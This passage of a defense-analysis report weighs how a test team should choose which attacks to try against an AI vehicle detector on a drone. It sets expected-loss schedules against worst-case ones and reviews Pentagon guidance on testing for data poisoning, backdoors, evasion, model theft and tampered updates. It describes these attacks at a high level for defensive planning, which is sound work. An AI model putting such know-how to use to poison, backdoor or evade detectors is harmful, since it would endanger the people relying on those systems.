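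A fourth team mixes the two rules. It tests the two attacks it most expects, decoys and dazzling, and spends its remaining five weeks on poisoning.

| Schedule | Attacks tested | Expected loss removed | Expected loss left | Largest untested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood order | Decoys, dazzling, patches | 26.8 | 17.0 | 100 |
| Expected loss | Decoys, dazzling, update | 31.0 | 12.8 | 100 |
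| Worst case | Poisoning, update, dazzling | 20.0 | 23.8 | 60 |
| Mixed | Decoys, dazzling, poisoning | 27.0 | 16.8 | 90 |

Likelihood order is a poor choice here because the mixed schedule removes slightly more expected loss and leaves a smaller worst case. The trade-off is between reducing expected loss and limiting the worst case. A team that moves from the expected-loss schedule to the worst-case one removes 11 fewer points of expected loss but lowers the largest untested loss from 100 to 60.

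The two schedules suit different kinds of danger. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) models how to divide a limited budget between sites to protect them. The best plan against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best plan against an enemy who chooses where to strike is to spread it so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither plan matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally. The drone team would do especially badly if it divided its ten weeks in proportion to expected loss, because only the decoy test would get enough time to finish.

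The case for the mixed schedule is less obvious. RAND's *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense* recommends a mix of capabilities that may not be the best for any single objective but works across as many possibilities as the budget allows. In the table, however, the mixed schedule is a less efficient compromise than the worst-case schedule. It raises expected loss by 4 points to lower the worst case by only 10, while the worst-case schedule raises expected loss by 11 points to lower the worst case by 40. A team would need another reason to prefer the mixed schedule, such as doubt about the estimate for poisoning.

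### If the chance of poisoning is wrong

The expected-loss schedule leaves out poisoning because its expected loss is 5 and the tampered update's is 9. If $q$ is the chance of poisoning, its expected loss is $100q$, so it displaces the update once

$$100q > 9, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.09.$$

The poisoning test takes two weeks longer, but the expected-loss schedule has two weeks to spare.

Suppose the team asks several analysts about poisoning, and their estimates range from 0.005 to 0.30. That range is plausible for an attack that leaves few traces, and 0.09 is well inside it. The expected loss remaining under each schedule then depends on which estimate is right.

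| Schedule | Chance 0.005 | Chance 0.05 | Chance 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood order | 12.5 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Expected loss | 8.3 | 12.8 | 37.8 |
| Worst case | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Mixed | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recommend robust optimization for choices like this one. The defender considers every set of probabilities consistent with what it knows, calculates each plan's highest possible expected loss, and picks the plan with the lowest such loss. This rule selects the mixed schedule, whose expected loss is at most 16.8, while that of the expected-loss schedule could reach 37.8. Brown and Cox describe the aim as "considering what an adversary might do based on his information" instead of guessing what it is likely to do. This resembles the distinction between capabilities-based and threat-based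 planning, but their method still uses probabilities and only keeps the team from relying on a single figure that nobody can defend.

But the answer depends on the range. If the highest credible chance of poisoning were 0.08, the expected-loss schedule would leave at most 15.8 and be the best choice. If the chance of a tampered update were equally uncertain and could also reach 0.30, the mixed schedule might leave 34.8, and the worst-case schedule would be the safest of the four. A manager who wants a particular test can therefore get it by widening one range and not another, so the team should make the analysts explain both ends of each range.

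Davis (2012) separates normal uncertainty, where people understand a problem well enough to calculate the odds, from deep uncertainty, where they don't know the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. The estimate for decoys may involve something close to normal uncertainty if the enemy has used them for years, but the estimate for poisoning does not. Davis wants analysts to check that leaving out an uncertain consideration hasn't changed their conclusion, and he thinks hedging is more valuable than the last bit of fine-tuning for the expected case. RAND researchers have applied related methods to a real budget question, which munitions to buy. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) warn that the Pentagon's existing planning processes may be vulnerable to failed predictions.

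People who prefer a single probability can cite Barry Ezell and colleagues, who argue in a paper Brown and Cox criticize that every probability, whether of terrorism or an earthquake, depends on what the person estimating it knows. On this view, an analyst who is unsure whether the chance is 0.005 or 0.30 should average the possibilities and act on the result. This method is consistent and would do well over many similar decisions, but the team makes this decision once and may not be able to say how much weight each analyst deserves. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes the milder point that probabilistic risk assessment gives numerical results but can contain large uncertainties and depend heavily on its assumptions.

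The team could also try to reduce its doubt, which Davis calls buying information. Suppose the chance of poisoning is either 0.005 or 0.30, and the estimate of 0.05 is a weighted average of the two. If intelligence officers could find out which is true before the team set its schedule, the team would use the expected-loss schedule in one case and the mixed schedule in the other. This would leave an expected loss of 9.6 instead of 12.8, a reduction of 3.2, which is more than the team would get from the four-week test of model theft. Finding out whether the chance of decoys is 0.70 or 0.90 would not reduce the loss, because the team would test decoys either way.

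### Planning for decades and planning for a year

The debate over the two planning models was about forces, and its conclusions may not apply to tests. Force planners have a strong reason to distrust predictions about enemies, because the equipment they plan for takes years to arrive and then stays in use for a long time. The GAO figure of more than 12 years to deliver a major new capability doesn't include the time in service. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) gives the example of American armored vehicles that were designed to fight the Soviet Union but were used in Iraq and Afghanistan. There, the Abrams tank burned more fuel than supply lines could easily deliver, and roadside bombs seriously endangered troop carriers. Danzig argues that routine predictions about the near future are generally right, but that forecasts years or decades ahead will probably prove wrong.

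A test team looks only a year or two ahead, so estimates of likelihood are more useful to it than to someone designing a tank for 2050.

The period may be shorter still for commercial AI models. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), a January memorandum requires the Pentagon's AI office to ensure that vendors can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that officials also want monthly figures on how quickly they deploy AI. A team that spent ten weeks testing one of these models could finish its report after the military had moved to the next. The 30-day target covers publicly released models, so it applies more directly to a language-model assistant than to a custom-built vehicle detector.

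Some predictions are hard even over short horizons. Danzig points out that the timing of an event is harder to predict than the event itself. European investors had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades, yet bond prices barely moved in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The drone team's estimates face the same difficulty, because each is the chance that the enemy will use an attack within twelve months. Its officers might be right that the enemy will eventually tamper with a model update but wrong about the year.

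Danzig also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who put more than 27,000 questions about political and economic events, such as elections, coups and treaties, to 284 experts. Tetlock found few signs that expertise made their forecasts better than simple benchmarks. His results are a reason for caution about estimates that depend on a decision by a few leaders, such as whether to start a secret poisoning program. They are less relevant to predicting whether truck crews who have used decoys all year will use them next month.

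Some attacks also outlast the model the team tests. If the developers keep using the same picture collection, a backdoor planted in it could return each time they retrain. Fixing how they collect pictures may therefore protect several versions of the detector, while fixing its response to one printed pattern may protect only the current version. The team's one-year estimates leave out this later benefit, so they undervalue the poisoning test.

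### The price of a hedge

A military that prepares for an unlikely war has to maintain ships, aircraft and people for it, often for decades. In *The Next National Defense Strategy*, Hoffman (2025) criticizes proposals to bring back a force built for two major wars and would set priorities among missions instead. He mentions a national debt of \$36 trillion and interest payments that could exceed \$1 trillion a year.

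In the drone example, hedging raises expected loss by 4 points under the mixed schedule or 11 under the worst-case one. Neither increase is trivial, because the team would be accepting more successful decoys or tampered files to guard against something that may never happen. But the team will probably test the drone again when the model changes. If it used the expected-loss schedule this year, it could use another ten weeks next year to test printed patches and poisoning, leaving only model theft untested. Much of the argument over which attacks to test would then be about the order in which to test them.

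This works only if the repairs last. Developers who retrain the detector may undo an earlier repair without noticing, and the team would then have to spend part of the second year repeating old tests. The drone also remains exposed until the second round, and an enemy could poison the pictures long before then.

Danzig's advice to the Pentagon would make force planning a little more like this. He wants it to buy more equipment meant for short use, favor equipment that users can adapt, and put off some design decisions until later in development. A test team could also put off decisions, for example by leaving the last three weeks of its schedule open until it has seen the first results.

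### Attacking your own system

Force planners can run exercises and simulations, but they can't fight a war in advance to find out how their forces would do. Testers can attack their own drone, which helps them estimate the losses in the table but not the chances.

An engineer might establish in an afternoon that the aircraft refuses any model file without a valid digital signature, and that few people hold the signing key. The loss of 90 for the update may then be much too high, and the team could test poisoning instead. The loss of 40 for printed patches assumes that they work from the drone's flying height. RAND's patterns failed above 100 feet, so a day's flying with a single patch might be enough to remove that test from the list. Quick trials like these help a capabilities-based team the most, because it has no other way to tell whether an attack is as serious as it sounds.

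Davis describes a method that could help to choose the trials. Planners first explore a wide range of scenarios and then look for a "spanning set", a few test cases so different that a force able to handle all of them could probably handle whatever happens. A RAND study of very fast long-range strikes, for example, arrived at three kinds of case, one each to test how quickly the United States could respond, whether it could find moving targets, and whether it could destroy buried facilities. A drone team could likewise look for attacks that each expose a different weakness.

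The promise of a spanning set is similar to the old promise of a bounding threat and needs the same caution. A spanning set uses several cases instead of one, but it still fails if planners overlook a kind of difficulty. This risk is greater for a detector than for an aircraft, because engineers understand much less about why detectors fail. For example, a model that resists one printed pattern may miss trucks under a slightly different one.

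Testers also can't measure every weakness equally well. The example assumes that five weeks of work remove the whole loss from poisoning, but no team can try every possible trigger for a backdoor. If the test and repair removed only a third of the loss, the chance of poisoning would have to exceed 0.27 before this test replaced the one for the tampered update. Backdoors are worrying because they are hard to find, but for the same reason testing may not be the best remedy, and controlling where the pictures come from might reduce the risk more.

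### Repairs that cover several attacks

In the example, each repair stops one attack. Real repairs often stop more than one. Suppose the developers respond to the tampered update by requiring a verified record of everything that goes into the model, from the pictures to the finished file, and that this also halves the expected loss from poisoning. The expected-loss schedule now removes $31 + 50q$ and the mixed schedule removes $22 + 100q$, so poisoning displaces the update only when

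$$50q > 9, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.18.$$

The shared repair makes the expected-loss schedule harder to beat, but only because that schedule happens to include an attack whose repair is useful elsewhere. The team would do better to ask the developers what they would change after each test, then rank those changes instead of the attacks. Capabilities-based planners do something similar when they prefer equipment useful in many wars, such as the fast transport ships the Pentagon bought before the 1991 Gulf War.

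Emergency planners have a similar idea, the all-hazards approach, which favors protection that works against every kind of emergency, from hurricanes to bombs. Zhuang and Bier (2007) object that this approach doesn't explicitly account for how a terrorist would respond, and that it focuses more on handling emergencies than preventing them. The verified record has the same limitation. An enemy who learns about it could recruit someone with authority to approve files, and the one repair meant to stop two attacks might then stop neither.

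### Enemies who change their methods

The arithmetic so far treats each chance of use as fixed, but Cox's objection that enemies respond to defenses applies here too. Suppose the developers defeat decoys, and the enemy shifts half of the effort it would have put into decoys to printed patches. The chance of patches rises from 0.12 to 0.52, and their expected loss rises from 4.8 to 20.8. This increase of 16 exactly cancels the benefit of testing decoys. The best use of the ten weeks would then be to test decoys, patches and the tampered update, a combination that none of the four teams chose.

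*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares several ways of including such responses by applying them to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Merrick and Parnell found that directly estimating the chances of different attacks is a complex judgment, especially when the attacker adapts. Methods that model the attacker's choice break that judgment into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts after the defender acts. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) presents such a model for biological terrorism. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell said that treating an enemy's decisions like natural hazards can change the ranking of risks and may understate them.

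Brown and Cox add that an enemy may learn something the defender doesn't know. In their example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can concentrate its money on one attack, cutting deaths from a success to 100,000, or divide it between the two, cutting deaths from a success by either to 200,000. An attacker with no further information picks B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, it will use B if it will and A if it won't. In that case, concentrating on B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the money saves 576,000.

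An enemy with a captured drone is in much the same position. It can try its disguises on the real detector and keep the ones that work, and the test team won't know which those are. Records of past attacks are less helpful against such an enemy. Brown and Cox show this with invented records in which type A attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time overall and type B attacks only 11 percent. Skilled attackers had nearly always used A and unskilled ones had mostly used B, but within each group B was about twice as likely to succeed. A defender who went by the overall rates would protect against A, and if that drove both groups to B, more attacks would get through.

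Ezell and colleagues suggested that intelligence analysts could allow for what terrorists know when estimating the chances of an attack. Brown and Cox answered that this might be "worse than useless" if the attacker knows things the analysts don't. That seems too strong as a general rule. An analyst who realized that the attacker could investigate B would expect it to choose B 60 percent of the time and A the rest, and would divide the money correctly. The method fails when analysts don't consider what the attacker could find out. Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios and Rios Insua apply to terrorism in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, falls between these positions because it accounts for both an intelligent opponent's strategy and uncertain outcomes.

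The comparison with force planning is useful but incomplete, because test results are harder for an enemy to observe than military forces. A rival government can watch another country's ships and bases for years, and may change its own forces before a war begins. An enemy facing the drone can rarely read a classified test report, so it learns that its decoys have stopped working only when they fail, or when it captures a drone and examines it.

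### What would favor each rule

Suppose the team can't tell whether it faces an enemy that will follow the estimated chances or one that will find the most harmful untested attack and use it. Let $r$ be the chance that it faces the second kind. The average harm is $12.8(1-r) + 100r$ under the expected-loss schedule and $23.8(1-r) + 60r$ under the worst-case schedule. The two are equal when

$$r = \frac{11}{51} \approx 0.22.$$

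If the chance of meeting such an enemy is below about 22 percent, the team should choose tests by expected loss. Above that, it should plan for the worst case. The mixed schedule is never the best of the three in this calculation. It helps when one estimate is in doubt, but a capable enemy could still tamper with the update.

The likelihood rule, in its expected-loss form, is therefore strongest when the team has long records of an enemy's methods and that enemy is slow to change them. The estimates must also be precise enough to decide between the options. An estimate of "between 1 and 8 percent" for poisoning is vague, but it would be good enough here because the whole range is below 9 percent. A much narrower estimate of "between 8 and 11 percent" wouldn't be, because it includes 9 percent, although the team would then lose at most 2 points by choosing wrongly.

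The case for the capability rule is stronger when the credible range for a harmful attack extends far above the point at which the schedule would change, as it does for poisoning in the example. It is also stronger when an enemy can study a captured system in private or switch methods easily, and when the test budget is larger. With 13 weeks instead of 10, the team could test decoys, dazzling, the update and poisoning, which is the expected-loss schedule plus the most harmful attack.

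The scores should also reflect whether the military can recover from a loss. Expected loss treats five losses of 20 as equal to one loss of 100. If decoys waste some missiles every month, commanders will notice and the developers can retrain the detector, but if a backdoor hides an armored brigade on the first day of an offensive, there may be no time for repairs. A team that thinks the hidden brigade is more than five times as bad as the wasted missiles should give it a higher score, even if that means extending the scale beyond 100. At 180 points, with its chance still at 5 percent, poisoning would tie with the tampered update.

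## What Pentagon test guidance asks for

A real program can't choose attacks as freely as the drone team in the example, because the Pentagon has rules for testing. Developmental testers work while engineers are still building a system, so they can find problems early enough to fix them. Operational testers later give the system to ordinary troops in conditions close to combat, and may attack it during a mission. The department wants both groups to start from intelligence about real enemies, as in threat-based planning. But it also requires them to try some attacks on AI systems whether or not any enemy has shown interest in those attacks, which is closer to capabilities-based planning.

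### Threats that intelligence officers have validated

The main rule for operational tests is in the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual on testing whether systems can survive threats from missiles to hacking. Testers must represent the adversaries' "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". Military staffs already describe an enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions, and the manual adds the word "validated". Department of War rules for testing certain cyber capabilities, issued after the department changed its name in September 2025, still require organizations to follow the manual.

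A validated threat is one whose description an intelligence authority has examined and accepted as sound. The idea predates the manual. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wanted cyber tests to show whether troops could do their jobs under "validated and representative cyber threat activity" (DOT&E, 2014). It later told programs to refer to a Defense Intelligence Agency threat assessment and to documents that the services or other parts of the department had validated (DOT&E, 2018). Validation makes it harder for a program manager to invent an enemy that the system can easily beat, or for a tester to invent one that no system could beat.

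It can also change which attacks a team tests. Decoys are the most likely of the six attacks in the drone example, and poisoned training data would do the most harm. Testing both takes eight of the ten weeks and leaves two for dazzling, which gives the mixed schedule. Suppose intelligence officers have validated tampering with a model update but not poisoning. The tampered update becomes the most dangerous validated attack, so the team tests decoys, the update and dazzling, even though it has learned nothing new about the harm poisoning would do. This schedule removes the most expected loss but leaves out the most harmful attack.

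A course of action is something an enemy could do, so intelligence officers might validate one without evidence that the enemy has decided on it. If they require that an attack has been observed, attacks that leave few traces will rarely be validated.

The Department of Defense partly allows for this problem. Before testers write a plan, they must carry out a mission-based risk assessment to work out how attacks could stop the system from doing its job. When they lack details about a specific threat, they should consider "categories or families of threats" instead. The drone team could therefore include poisoning in its assessment without a report that any particular army has tried it. But the rule on validated courses of action still applies to the operational test, so the team could still have to leave poisoning out of that test.

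Testers must also consider threats over the system's expected life, whereas the drone team estimated only the first year. Suppose the drone stays in service for ten years and the chance of poisoning is 5 percent in each year, independent of the others. The chance that it happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

In the first year, an enemy is 16 times as likely to use decoys as poisoning. Over ten years, the enemy is almost certain to use decoys at least once, but that is only about two and a half times as likely as using poisoning at least once. Decoys would do harm repeatedly, so the longer period doesn't automatically make poisoning the higher priority for testing.

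### Attacks that every AI program must include

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These systems must go through the same survivability testing as others, and the tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". This requirement doesn't depend on how likely an enemy is to use these techniques, so a program with a vehicle detector can't leave out poisoning just because no intelligence report mentions an enemy using it. Testers must also consider how an enemy could attack the data, the model and the sensors.

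Some of the terms are a poor guide for testers. Interrogation means querying an AI system. The department defines extraction as retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques, which isn't how security researchers usually use the word. A program could satisfy that definition without finding out whether an enemy with a captured drone could copy the detector. The department also defines poisoning more broadly than usual, to include tampering with validation and test data. An enemy could in principle corrupt the test pictures so that a bad detector passes. The department requires a separate set of test pictures that developers never see, which makes this harder for an enemy who has broken into the developer's computers.

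The list of required attacks makes tests more varied, but it is a poor way to divide limited testing time. In the drone example, only the four-week model theft test involves querying and copying the model, and it also covers evasion. The poisoning test takes another five weeks. A team that fully tested every required type would complete those two tests and have one week left, which is too short for any other test.

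| How the team reads the rules | Attacks tested | Weeks | Expected loss left | Largest untested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely and most dangerous, with poisoning validated | Decoys, poisoning, dazzling | 10 | 16.8 | 90 |
| Most likely and most dangerous, without poisoning validated | Decoys, tampered update, dazzling | 8 | 12.8 | 100 |
| A complete test of every required type | Poisoning, model theft | 9 | 35.8 | 90 |

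The complete tests leave more than twice as much expected loss as the first schedule and don't limit the worst case any further. But the department doesn't specify how much testing each type of attack needs. The team could spend a day or two on each type and use the remaining weeks for the attacks that matter most. A manager who wanted a good report could also stop after those few days and truthfully state that the drone had faced every required attack.

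The manual gives testers a large advantage over an enemy. Test organizations are supposed to work with the program manager to write contracts that give them access to the training data, the model's design and its trained parameters, so they can carry out white-box attacks without stealing anything. They can also withhold some of this information from their own attackers to measure how much it helps an attack, as RAND did in its experiments.

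The argument over point scenarios also applies to test data. The Department of Defense wants the separate test data to draw on existing scenarios, such as those defense planners use, but also to include examples unlike anything in the training data. Testers must define the full range of conditions the system will operate in and justify their conclusions across that range.

The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The department plans to add them when test methods mature. The manual covers the vehicle detector but not an assistant that summarizes foreign web pages for analysts, even though prompt injection is an obvious way to attack that assistant. Congress partly addressed this gap in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It ordered a department-wide policy on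 AI security that covers prompt injection, model tampering, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. It also called for security requirements for companies that supply AI to the department. Like the manual, the act lists kinds of attack regardless of who the attacker might be.

### Average and worst-case performance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives developmental testers nonbinding advice. The department accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and it advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately because the two may need different methods.

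To measure average performance, testers can use a traditional method called design of experiments. They choose a set of conditions, measure performance in each, and estimate performance for the conditions in between. Suppose the detector finds 90 percent of trucks from 50 meters up and 86 percent from 100 meters. A tester might estimate about 88 percent at 75 meters. That estimate is sound if performance changes smoothly, as it usually does with an aircraft's speed or a gun's range. But a machine-learning model can change its answer sharply after a tiny change in its input, so a particular combination of height, shadow and paint at 75 meters might hide nearly every truck.

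The Department of Defense recommends looking for such combinations by red-teaming in sequence, with testers using each result to choose the next test. If trucks become slightly harder to find in long shadows, the testers try longer shadows, then shadows with a striped tarpaulin. Software can automate the search, but the existing tools need a simulation that the department has accredited, or formally accepted as good enough for that use. RAND's printed patterns worked far better in computer tests than over the desert, so a team should check any failure it finds in simulation with a real truck.

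A search for the model's worst performance resembles capabilities-based planning because testers examine the system without asking who would attack it. However, the search doesn't limit what an attacker can do unless the team adds a limit. It may find that changing 400 scattered pixels makes the model miss a truck, although no truck crew could produce that change from the ground. Such a result may help developers improve the model, but the team shouldn't rank it alongside attacks an enemy could carry out.

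The department deferred AI-specific cyber risks to a third version of a separate guidebook on cyber developmental testing. In July 2025, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity, presented an outline of that version, with appendices on threat assessment, the ways into a system, and supply chains. Binding rules for cyber developmental tests followed in February 2026.

### From threat assessment to test plan

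The new rules are in the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that applies to all the department's systems, including early prototypes. Under the manual, the drone's program manager sets up a cyber working group before asking companies for bids. The group includes AI experts where appropriate.

The group asks an intelligence organization to analyze the threats to the drone. The program may also have a validated online life cycle threat report, a standing intelligence document about the dangers a system will face in use. The group uses this report "as available", so it can proceed without one. This requirement is looser than the one for operational tests, which makes sense early on, when the drone may exist only as a design and intelligence officers have little information to work from.

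Meanwhile, the group identifies every connection, piece of software, supplier and person that an attacker could use against the drone, and works out which functions the mission can't do without. It would probably find much the same entry points as before.

The group then combines these findings in a mission-based cyber risk assessment. One way to do this is through an exercise that the Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) calls "wargame-like". In a session about the drone, some participants might play intruders who want to replace the model file. The ground crew would explain when they load a new file and what they check, and the engineers what the aircraft does if the file has no valid signature. Within a day, the group might find that the attack would fail, or that it would succeed with a single stolen password.

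The group uses the assessment to rank the parts of the system and the data that need testing. It must consider the ways into the system, its critical functions, its design, its known weaknesses and the threat analysis. Because the threat analysis is only one of these factors, the system's own weaknesses can raise an attack's priority even if the attack barely appears in intelligence reports.

Developmental testers attack the drone, developers repair it, and the testers try again. The testers must check whether the risk assessment was right and, as far as the test allows, look for weaknesses it missed. They may first search the system for existing malicious code or backdoors. The Department of War also wants them to assess what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once. This would cover the intruder who raises the detector's threshold so that a weak roof sheet can hide a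 truck. If the drone also flies itself, the testers can consult the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), whose methods include adversarial testing.

For the operational test, a second working group updates the risk assessment and turns it into attack scenarios, each with recommended repairs and tests. The test plan then lists every attack technique with its conditions and aim and, where applicable, describes how intelligence or other officials have validated the threats.

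Cyber testers must also try different starting positions unless one doesn't apply to the system. The Department of Defense lists three:

- an attacker with neither physical access nor access through software or a network
- an attacker with both
- an attacker with software or network access but no physical access

This part of the plan is capabilities-based because it depends on what an attacker can reach. But the list leaves out a fourth combination, physical access without software access. A soldier who has just picked up a crashed drone has only physical access, and the team should want to know how long it would take him to access the drone's model.

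The department wants cyber test teams to have "freedom of exploration", limited by safety, the law and the test plan. Testers who notice an unexpected weakness can pursue it even if it wasn't in any intelligence report. It's less clear whether they have the same freedom with a printed sheet or a bucket of paint, which aren't obviously cyber attacks. A program that wants its testers to improvise on the range should write that into the test plan.

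When testers can't carry out an attack in full, they can use a white card, an instruction to assume that a step has already happened. For the backdoor, they might train a copy of the detector on altered pictures and use a white card to assume that the enemy had planted them. The result would show how much harm the backdoor does, but not whether an enemy could get the pictures past the developers. Testers have to report each white card and its effect on the results, so that commanders don't mistake the assumption for a finding.

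The group updates the risk assessment at each major program decision and whenever the enemy, the drone or its mission changes. It also uses the test results to correct the assessment.

### Who pays for the tests and who checks them

The program manager has to provide the money, schedule, test ranges, spare equipment and red teams, but is also responsible for delivering the drone and may be reluctant to pay for weeks of testing that could delay it. Red teams also need certification from the National Security Agency to attack systems on the department's networks, though that certification doesn't show that they can design a roof pattern or plant a backdoor in a training set.

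DARPA is trying to build a red team with those skills through its SABER program. A test team could use the program's results to estimate how well an attack works and what it requires. But DARPA is a research agency, and in 2025 it was still answering bidders' questions about SABER. Even if the research succeeds, someone will have to train and pay for enough red teams to serve ordinary programs.

DOT&E must approve the operational test plan for programs on a special oversight list, and testers must submit the plan at least 30 days before the test. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military members and one senior leader. He argued that it had been doing redundant work that the law didn't require.

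The cut left fewer people to notice when a plan covers every required type of attack but tests only the easiest version of each. A reviewer also needs some knowledge of machine learning to see that a test with one yellow square provides little evidence about other backdoor triggers. The cut didn't directly reduce testing time for a team like the drone's, because the program manager pays for testing and the services' own agencies conduct most operational tests. Programs outside the oversight list don't need the office's approval, so they depend more on their own working groups.

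### What the program still has to decide

Under these rules, all six of the drone team's attacks belong on its list. Decoys and printed patches count as evasion. Dazzling is covered because the Department of Defense requires survivability tests to consider lasers and other electromagnetic attacks. The cyber tests cover the tampered update. The AI manual lists poisoning by name, and model theft counts as interrogation, even if it doesn't fit the manual's odd definition of extraction. But the team has time to test only some of these attacks.

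The 2024 manuals contain no formula for choosing among attacks. They don't set a probability below which a team can ignore an attack, a number of test days for each required type, or a common capability ceiling for attacks on AI. Validated threat reports can provide a ceiling where they exist, but for other attacks the working group has to decide how many engineers, captured drones and months to assume the enemy has. At a nuclear site, a government authority makes that decision instead of the operator. The drone's working group includes independent operational testers, which gives some protection against a manager who wants an easy test, though the group still works within the program's budget and schedule.

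The program also has to decide how much time to leave for exploration. The expected-loss schedule takes eight of the ten weeks, leaving testers two to follow up surprises. The mixed schedule takes all ten. A team that adds poisoning because it is the most dangerous attack therefore gives up the tampered-update test and its only time to look for attacks nobody had thought of.
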